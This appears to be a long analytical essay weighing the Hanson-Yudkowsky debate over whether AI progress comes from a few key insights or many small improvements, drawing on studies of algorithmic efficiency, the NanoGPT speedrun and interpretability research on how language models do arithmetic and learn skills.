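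Hanson's view of compute held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. In 2012 AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with a kind of neural network that had existed for decades. Graphics chips made it practical to train a much larger network than before. The compute used for leading AI systems then grew very quickly for years.

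Someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have been badly surprised by how the field developed. He can fairly reply that he was estimating what the best possible design would need, and that wasteful methods do not show what an efficient one could do. Running a trained model also takes far less compute than training it. It is also hard to separate the effects of hardware from those of ideas, because nobody can test whether researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's chips or from today's papers.

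Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI projects would share their improvements. Yudkowsky expected that a discovery made in one system would be hard to move to another, because researchers were using very different architectures. Hanson thought this variety was typical of a young technology and that designs would become more alike. Hanson's prediction was much better. Most leading systems now use some version of the Transformer, and an improvement to it can help with language, images and speech at once.

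He was less clearly right about sharing what the systems have learned. Engineers often adapt a trained network to a new task, and they can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, though usually only if both started from the same partly trained version. A company can't easily move what one language model has learned about chemistry into another that it trained separately, so it usually trains the new model on similar data or on the old one's answers.

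Hanson and Yudkowsky's most important disagreement here is about human content, and the evidence is split. Hanson held that any mind would depend heavily on content people had accumulated over centuries. Yudkowsky thought the right architecture could recreate much of this and soon go beyond it. AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky's view, while language models mostly support Hanson's. Developers train language models on a large part of everything people have written, and put much effort into choosing how much of it should be computer code, scientific papers or text in other languages. Sutton wanted machines that can discover things as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered". Language models contain much of what people have discovered, although they learned it by a general method.

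General-purpose models have become far more capable since most of these judgements were made, and by 2026 they had weakened Hanson's reply to AlphaGo Zero. He had said that the program was narrow, and that the best evidence would be how complicated strong, broad systems turned out to be. The leading models can write software, solve hard mathematical problems and discuss law or medicine without a separate architecture for each subject. This is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected when he argued in 2008 that a machine able to do one demanding human job, such as biological research, could also learn many others.

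The same models support Hanson's view in other ways. They learned from human writing and needed an enormous amount of compute, and several companies have models of similar ability. Their makers also connect them to search engines, calculators and programs for running code, so the complete product has many more parts than the network's basic design.

Developers now also train these models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, especially in mathematics and programming. The models can then go beyond the examples people gave them, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero did, but they have already learned a vast amount of human knowledge before this training begins. Nobody has yet built a comparably broad model that learned without any human writing. Such a model would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky than a program that plays Go.

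## How many ideas account for the progress of language models?

Language models have improved partly because developers trained them with more compute and partly because they found better methods and better data. Only the second kind of improvement needs new ideas, so counting the ideas requires separating the two. To do this, researchers usually ask how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of ability. If one model needed 100 units of compute and a model trained a year later needs only 25 to do equally well, the methods have become four times as efficient. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data.

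### How fast the methods improve

A single benchmark is little use for measuring progress over several years, because models soon get nearly everything on it right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. This puts models that were never tested on the same benchmark on one scale, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

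To estimate what compute contributes, Ho and his co-authors used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta had trained the models within each family in the same way but at different sizes. On average, capability rose by 0.168 when compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). In the wider data, the leading models gained 0.297 a year beyond what their growth in compute explained. To get that gain from compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute each year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

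This result depends heavily on which model family is used to calculate the first number. The estimated improvement is fourfold each year using the LLaMA 2 models alone and twentyfold using the LLaMA 3.1 models.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that each reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. This measures how little compute later developers need to match an existing ability, which may take few new ideas. For example, they can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

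| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho's 2024 study | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores and the LLaMA families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 for the next year, with 20 as the central guess |
| Epoch AI | Best guess from existing studies, including later stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

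We can't tell from any of these rates how many ideas developers had, because a sixfold gain could come from one idea or from sixteen improvements of 12% each.

### Removing the improvements one at a time

Anson Ho's 2024 study implied that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one feature at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to predict text equally well.

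Most of the features mattered rather little. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that rescales signals inside the network. A newer rule for adjusting the weights gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44, and a change to the function that each unit applies to its signals gave 1.17. Different schedules for changing the size of the weight adjustments during training made less than 5% difference.

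The gains also overlapped. If the separate gains from four of the changes had multiplied, they would have made the network 3.55 times as efficient. When Gundlach and his co-authors reversed all four at once, efficiency differed by a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T's engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T. An experiment that swaps out one part can therefore exaggerate how much that part contributed to progress.

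Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to Transformers, made the small network 7.9 times as efficient. They then added other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of cutting text into units, and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each unit of text. That brought the total gain to about 76-fold, still a factor of 290 short of 22,000.

### Improvements that grow with scale

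Much of the missing gain seems to come from scale-dependent improvements, which help more when developers use more compute. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one unit at a time and keep a running summary. A Transformer can instead connect each word directly with every earlier word. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at many sizes to see how quickly each improved.

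They measured loss, a score for how badly a network predicts the next piece of text, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the part that no model could remove. The remaining loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers, where C is compute. Halving it therefore takes 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much compute for an LSTM and 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much for a Transformer. With each halving, the Transformer's compute advantage becomes about 18 times as large.

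The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the highest loss compared and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Its estimated advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017. By contrast, Transformers with and without the four newer features improved with scale at nearly the same rate, so those features give about the same advantage at any size.

Their other scale-dependent improvement was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most additional compute on a larger network. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.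 As compute grows, the older rule leaves networks with less and less text for their size, so correcting it becomes more valuable.

Gundlach and his co-authors extrapolated these results to the compute that developers used in 2023 and found a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers multiplied efficiency by 352, a better balance between network size and the amount of training text by 3.7, and everything else they counted by 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer supplied 72% of the gain and the better balance 16%. The effective number of improvements is therefore about 1.8, compared with about six for solar panels, which is close to what the few-insights view predicts.

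However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a very long way. Their largest networks had under 30 million weights, and the 2023 level of compute they extrapolated to was more than 10,000 times what any of their experiments used. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction can move the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curve still has to pass through the results at small sizes. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. In all the variations they tried, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

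Scale-dependent improvements also make yearly rates of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. Suppose developers adopt mixture-of-experts Transformers and then only increase their compute each year. Their methods would seem to become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, while staying exactly twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Measured progress can therefore remain rapid for years after the last new idea if the baseline is old enough.

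### Was the Transformer one idea?

The 72% share depends on treating the Transformer as a single improvement. The Transformer's main ingredient is attention, which lets a network calculate how much each of the other words matters to the one it is working on. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention for machine translation in 2014, as an addition to a network that still read one word at a time. The Google researchers who published the Transformer in 2017 also used shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, a method of rescaling signals, and a way of marking the order of words. Other researchers had already developed versions of all three. The Google team's boldest step was to drop word-by-word reading and rely on attention instead.

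Hanson could fairly call this a rearrangement of existing ideas, which is how the older AI researchers he cited in 2011 saw most new architectures. Yudkowsky could answer that this one rearrangement was worth more than all the other improvements on the list combined.

If we split the Transformer's share equally among five ideas, the effective number rises from 1.8 to about seven, which is still small. But an equal split has no particular justification, because Gundlach and his co-authors did not test attention or the shortcuts separately. The parts may also all be necessary, in which case dividing the credit among them means little. A Transformer without attention could not connect one word with another, and a deep one without the shortcuts is very hard to train.

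The Transformer also trains faster because it can process all the words of a training text at the same time, which suits graphics chips, while an LSTM has to finish one word before it starts the next. Gundlach and colleagues' measure leaves out this advantage because they counted calculations rather than hours. Without the extra speed, developers might never have trained language models at the sizes where the reduction in calculations became so large.

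### Better text

Every network in these experiments learned from the same collection of text, so the experiments could not measure the effect of better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, describes an attempt to measure it. The researchers took one published network recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

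Over these years, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, text supplied about two-thirds of the combined gain. Multiplying the two gains would give a 44-fold total, but the yearly rate for both together implies about 15-fold, so the gains overlapped somewhat.

This is evidence for Hanson's belief that content matters more than architecture. The 2019 collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, while later ones drew on the whole web and used programs that learn to predict which pages will help a model. But the oldest and newest recipes both used Transformers, so the comparison begins after the largest change in architecture. Better text may also help small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad pages. The researchers suspect that newer recipes helped mainly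 by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models can't measure.

It is unclear how many ideas the better text required. Training a program to choose good pages is one idea, and a developer can apply it to billions of pages. Removing duplicates, extracting text from web pages and mixing sources require many smaller choices, and nobody seems to have measured the value of each.

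### Seventy-seven records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Its history, like Stockfish's, shows individual improvements in unusual detail. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, so each record was on average less than 5% faster than the one before.

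METR graded each record by how hard the idea was to find. The records it graded as shallow or moderate together made training about 21 times as fast. In logarithmic terms, that is 89% of the gain, while deep ideas and breakthroughs supplied about 11%. One shallow record gave a 30% speedup by using a new software library. The most important deep idea was Muon, a rule for adjusting weights. Contributors invented it for the contest, and developers later used it in the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

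The results are similar over a shorter period. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes with rough estimates of the time each one saved, from half a second to four seconds. The largest saving is 14% of the total, and the effective number of changes is about 11. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* suggests that the faster times came mostly from doing fewer calculations rather than doing the same calculations faster, so the contest seems to measure the same sort of progress as the other studies.

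These results are close to what the many-component view predicts for an innovation record, but the contest could not have revealed an advance like the Transformer, because contributors started from GPT-2, which is already a Transformer. The record of fuel use in steam engines has a similar limit, since it starts with Newcomen's engine. Techniques published elsewhere and used unchanged gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work gave 3-fold, and new inventions gave 1.6-fold. An idea that was originally hard to find can count as shallow here because a contributor only had to copy it.

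Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, ran a similar experiment on a much older network. In 2022 he rebuilt a 1989 program that learned to read handwritten digits, then added methods developed since. His copy of the original made 82 mistakes on 2,007 digits. Changing how it scored answers raised the number of mistakes to 87, and a newer rule for adjusting the weights cut it to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, to give the network more varied examples, cut it to 43. Finally, he switched off some units at random during training and changed the function that the units apply, which left 32 mistakes.

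About 55% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from shifting the images, though the order of Karpathy's changes may have affected this share. Thirty-three years of research had cut the errors by about 60%, a modest gain compared with the growth in computing power. The original network took three days to train, while the copy took about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

He also tried a tiny Transformer for images, with about as many weights as the 1989 network, and it did not match the older design. Anyone comparing the two designs at that size would have rejected the Transformer. The same problem affects every test on small networks, including the speedrun, whose network has 124 million weights.

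Researchers who look for scale-dependent improvements may therefore have to use a lot of compute to discover that an idea is good. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some valuable ideas might even make small networks worse. Conversely, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many methods look good at small scale but not at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

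Small improvements still matter in large models. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed GPT-4 to many small changes that added up, according to TubeGraph's summary. OpenAI has never published a list of these changes, so outsiders cannot check how much more some mattered than others. OpenAI also trained GPT-4, a later Transformer, with far more compute than GPT-3, and Altman's remark does not separate the effects of the small changes from the effects of size.

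### Steps in the record scores

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models from different years on one scale, using the method that Ho and his co-authors developed. In its 2026 table, the record score rises by about 41 points from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The two largest steps came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview (5.9 points) and o1 (6.1 points), which together account for about 29% of the rise.

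Both were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. If we credit both steps entirely to that idea, it accounts for a little under a third of the progress over three and a half years, and the rest came in smaller steps. Large steps therefore made up a greater share of progress than in the speedrun, but a much smaller share than in the history that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The index starts almost six years after researchers published the Transformer.

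The steps are a poor measure of ideas, however, because their size depends partly on when companies release models. A company that waits a year will probably make a larger step than one that releases three models in that time. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained 0.35 units a year on their original scale until about April 2024 and 0.69 a year after that. OpenAI's o1-mini, which came out with o1-preview, was 0.35 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model released less than three months earlier. By the measure AI Impacts used for other technologies, o1-mini was about nine months ahead of the earlier trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts counted as a jump.

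The size of a step also depends on which scores the researchers include. In the index table, the steps to o1-preview and to o1 are nearly equal, but in the 2025 paper, the step to o1-mini is large and o1 is only 0.12 above it. Epoch AI recalculates every model's score as new results arrive, so an old step can grow or shrink years later.

Developers also trained newer models with more compute, and reasoning models use much more compute for each answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as a conventional model would from ten times the training compute. The steps on the index do not show how much of that gain came from the idea and how much from letting the models work for longer.

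### If the gains are small, must progress be slow?

Hanson's argument against a sudden takeover by one AI depends on small improvements taking time to accumulate, and automated research could remove much of that delay. The speedrun contributors set a record about once every nine days. If a machine had found the same improvements ten times as fast, the 31-fold speedup would have taken a little over two months.

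Researchers usually study this possibility with a number r, which measures the returns to research. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, efficiency is multiplied by 2^r. Suppose that whenever efficiency doubles, a company can also run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.41 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 71% as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work as the last and takes twice as long. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1, whether individual improvements are large or small.

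According to Epoch AI, estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Some assume that efficiency triples each year, so a faster rate would raise them and make runaway progress more likely. But the estimates credit research effort with gains that came partly from using more compute on a few scale-dependent ideas, and correcting that would lower them. The Epoch AI author concluded that this makes runaway progress less likely, though still possible.

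The few-insights view could therefore imply slower progress than Yudkowsky expected. If most of the gain comes from a few ideas whose benefits appear only in very large networks, even thousands of AI researchers would have to wait for the hardware to test them. Many small gains that work at any size would be easier for a machine to find, because it could test them in experiments that need little compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar point about better training text. An automated researcher could train models on different selections of text and keep whichever worked best.

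AI systems have already found some small gains of this kind. METR mentions that autoresearch, Karpathy's program for running experiments automatically, has found ways to speed up the training of nanochat, a small language model. Four of the 77 speedrun records are credited to an AI agent alongside a human. One agent, Station, found that a setting in the training program had no effect, an error that human contributors had missed for months. METR judged none of the four ideas deep, but warns that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially as nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed.

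Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work on the speedrun autonomously and published the logs of about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at trying different settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed the latest human records to keep improving. If that remains true, automated research could speed up the small steps while large ideas still come at the pace of human research.

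The agents are improving quickly at the small steps, though. Anthropic gives its models the task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold with an earlier Claude model to about 52-fold with a later one. A 3-fold speedup is equivalent to about ten successive improvements of 12%, and a 52-fold speedup to about 35. The figures depend on how inefficient the original code was, and a speedup to a fixed piece of code is easier to check than a decision about what to build next.

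So far, gains on such tasks have not sped up AI development as a whole to the same degree. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Writing and testing code is only part of producing a better model. If a company does half of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. An automated researcher could still collect small gains quickly enough to put one company far ahead, but only if it also sped up large training runs, the choice of research questions and whatever else still takes people months.

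## Does a trained network use a few general procedures or many special ones?

The efficiency studies counted ideas that people put into designing and training language models, but they did not examine what a trained network contains. A design based on a handful of ideas could produce a network that solves every problem with one general procedure, or one that uses a separate trick for every kind of problem.

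Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer this question by examining the parts of trained networks. When a network reads "226 - 68 =", each of its units, called neurons, has a level of activity that a computer can record. A neuron may be active without affecting the answer, so researchers also interfere with the network. They can disable a part, which is called ablation, or they can run the network on a second problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and copy one part's activity from that run into the first. If the answer then shifts from 158 towards 38, that part was carrying information the network used. The parts that together account for most of the network's performance on a task make up a circuit.

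### Adding on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a Transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network memorised these pairs and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training set it began to answer nearly all the rest correctly.

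The network had found a method based on trigonometry. It turns each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations. A standard identity, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, gives the combined rotation from the two separate ones. For every possible answer c, the network then calculates

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

and k is a whole number that sets how many times the angle goes round as the numbers run from 0 to 112. The result is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller otherwise. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer still scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. All five waves peak together only at the right answer.

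This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores for every answer to every problem, about 1.4 million scores. The error rose sharply when Nanda and his co-authors removed any one of the five waves from the output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five waves. These results are roughly what the few-insights view predicts. But 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed just one of the five waves, so even a single compact method took hundreds of neurons.

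*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes image-generating networks that learned the same method from pictures of numbers. But networks trained with other settings can learn a different method, which researchers nicknamed the pizza. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that one network can contain several methods at once.

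### Thousands of narrow rules

Arithmetic looks quite different inside language models that learned it from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them, including two of Meta's Llama 3 models. They gave the models short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, and used the copying technique to find the circuit responsible. In the smaller Llama model, the circuit accounted for 96% of performance. For each operation, only about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers mattered much, or about 3,200 in total, and roughly 45% of these were important for that operation alone.

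Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the 31 numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get a boost from both. Each rule has a small effect, but for 226 − 68 enough of them boost 158 to give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and they matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of rule.

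The researchers tested the idea by removing neurons. The intact model got 95% of the test problems right. Removing every neuron of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems where that type of rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model often still answered correctly because other rules favoured the right answer. The researchers then identified the rules that applied to each problem and removed neurons from several types at once. In one of the models, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The many-component view predicts this growing loss of accuracy.

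Problems that the smaller Llama model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly weaker support to the correct answer. The models' mistakes therefore did not come from having too few rules.

However, the number of rules may depend partly on how researchers look for them. Nikankin and his co-authors defined the types themselves after studying patterns of activity, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60%. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives an example of how the choice of analysis can mislead. Earlier researchers had found that networks which multiply on a clock seemed to use every possible wave rather than a compact method, but their analysis was suited to addition. On a clock with seven hours, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying numbers therefore amounts to adding their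 exponents. When the paper described the numbers by their exponents, it found the same sort of compact method as for addition.

Something similar could be partly true of language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that they represent each number by its size and its positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that responded only to the position on the period-2 circle would appear to follow a rule for even numbers, and one that responded only to the period-10 circle would appear to follow a rule about last digits. Many of the narrow rules could then be different ways of reading one shared representation. However, Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that such periodic patterns are only part of a more complicated mechanism, and a model that represents numbers this way still needs a way to add them.

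The conditions of training probably explain much of the contrast. Nanda's network was trained on a single task and went through the same pairs 40,000 times, under a penalty on large weights that discouraged memorising. It never learned the general method without that penalty or something like it. A language model is trained on arithmetic scattered among text about everything else, and a rule that is right most of the time already lowers its error.

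### Special parts and shared parts

Anthropic's researchers have traced a wider range of tasks in a commercial model. Neurons in large networks are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore developed a method that replaces neurons with "features", which are active more rarely and often have a recognisable meaning, such as the state of Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They mapped which features influenced which others as the model responded to a prompt, then checked the main links by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

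To add 36 and 59, the model works along two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other contains a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school, so asking a model is not a reliable way to count its procedures.

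A component can perform a very narrow computation that the model uses in very different contexts. The feature for 6 and 9, for example, is also active outside explicit arithmetic problems. It is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It also helps the model complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

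The model also uses some of the same components for different languages. The researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The circuits contained 27 features that seemed not to belong to any one language, and 20 of these were active on all three prompts. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that general components become more common as models become more capable.

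But special components exist alongside general ones. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and it also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found several such paths, some cooperating and some competing, for almost every prompt they studied.

The researchers' method can't show how many components the network has, because they chose the number of features in their replacement model, 30 million, themselves. Two features may also belong to the same mechanism, in which case there is more sharing than there appears to be. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those were probably the simpler cases.

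### A shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more central kind of shared machinery. They started from a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processors working separately and a small common workspace. According to the theory, information in the workspace is available to all the processors, and people can put it into words.

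To look for something similar in language models, Gurnee and colleagues took each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary and calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts to separate a general readiness to use a word from the word's role in one sentence. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at a time, and they often correspond to a concept the model is using but has not written. For example, while one model counted to five, the patterns for "halfway" and "done" became active, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

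When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many routine inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of its features lie outside the workspace, but many circuits read from the workspace and write to it, more than they do with other patterns. Kovacs and Conway proposed a similar arrangement for people, in which many specific processes share a smaller set of executive ones.

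The resemblance to the brain is limited. The theory relies on signals that circulate between brain regions, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each piece of text it produces. The new technique also finds only concepts that fit into a single vocabulary item, so it probably misses part of the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the finding from a neuroscience perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but while they wrote, Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore less independent than a review of a finished paper.

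Nobody designed a workspace into these models, so if the finding holds up, training can produce general mechanisms as well as special rules without anyone having the idea first.

### Skills in order of use

Adding numbers and giving opposites are a tiny sample of what a language model can do. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggested that a network's abilities consist of a great many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, each either learned or not learned. They compared these pieces to Minsky's mindless agents. The theory is meant to explain why a network's average error falls smoothly as the network grows, even though some abilities seem to appear abruptly.

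Suppose we rank the skills by how often a network needs them, and the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(a+1)). Each prediction depends on one skill, and the network makes a fixed amount of extra error whenever it lacks that skill. It learns the most useful skills first. After learning n of them, it still makes errors on everything that needs skill n + 1 or later, so the remaining error is the sum of those frequencies. For large n, this sum is close to the area under the curve:

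remaining error ∝ ∫ from n to ∞ of k^(−(a+1)) dk = n^(−a)/a

If a is 0.5, a network with 100 skills lacks the one it needs about 8% of the time, and a network with 10,000 skills about 0.8% of the time, so a hundredfold increase in skills cuts the error tenfold. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the error falls with network size in the same way.

The curve looks smooth because the later steps are small. When a is 0.5, the most common skill covers 38% of cases and the hundredth covers about 0.04%. The network may learn the hundredth skill all at once, but the average would change too little for anyone to notice. Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial task made of 500 separate puzzles. Networks learned the puzzles abruptly, one after another, while the average error fell steadily. In a similar experiment with 64 puzzles, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026),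 in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found that the drop in average error was 22.6 times as drawn out as the typical drop for a single puzzle.

The implied exponent is far smaller for real text. Michaud and his co-authors measured how error fell with size in the Pythia language models and found that a was about 0.083. At that rate, a network would need about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its remaining error. If the same pattern held for every skill, the ten most common skills would supply about 22% of the possible improvement, and the first thousand would supply less than half. The effective number would be about 105. By this measure, text prediction depends on far more than ten pieces, though these are pieces the network learns, not insights that a designer needs.

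To see whether language models contain such skills, the researchers took 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same weights. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group size would fall with rank at a slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two slopes are compatible, but their agreement is weak evidence for the theory. If the true slope were −1.24, halving the error would take about 18 times as many skills, rather than 4,200 times as many.

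Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, provide better evidence. They tracked the error on individual pieces of text in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. The error on a given piece typically stayed high, fell over a fairly short period and then levelled off. The drop came at about the same point in training when they repeated the run from a different random start. The error fell early for many pieces and later for fewer, and they could reconstruct the shape of the overall error curve from the timing alone. They also used the timing to choose which texts to give a model more of at a later stage, which made its error fall 11% faster.

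### Where the model strains

A drop in error on one piece of text doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned one skill. Michaud and colleagues found that as models grew, they usually improved on a given word at several sizes, not just one. The researchers could explain this if most words depend on many skills, but they acknowledged that treating learning as gradual might be simpler. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the error on each piece of text to find its main drop, but this method can hide smaller drops.

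Even a truly sudden gain can have a gradual cause. In Nanda's network, the trigonometric method formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Performance on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) likewise describes networks that build up useful internal features before they suddenly master a task.

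*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the original theory also treats skills as independent. Minniti and colleagues revised it so that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by how often the network needs it, and the difficulty depends on what the network already knows. For instance, calculating x⁸ is much easier to learn once the network can square a number, because it can then square three times. Under this rule, a skill that the network needs ten times as often as another still takes twice as long to learn if it is twenty times as difficult.

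Experiments show that the data can determine whether a network learns general parts or shortcuts. Researchers trained networks on simple puzzles and on harder ones that used the simple ones as a step. When the two kinds were about equally common, the networks learned the simple puzzles first, apparently as a step toward the harder ones. When the harder puzzles were five times as common as the simple ones, the networks learned most of the harder ones first, apparently by solving them directly without using the simple ones.

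The original theory assumes that the n-th skill takes time proportional to n^(a+1) to learn, so error should fall in proportion to training time raised to the power −a/(a+1), or −1/3 when a is 0.5. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that error usually falls faster than this with longer training, although the theory predicts the effect of network size well. The paper proposes another model, in which a network learns skills one after another like falling dominoes, but that model does not fit all the observations either.

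### Do narrow rules point to a missing insight?

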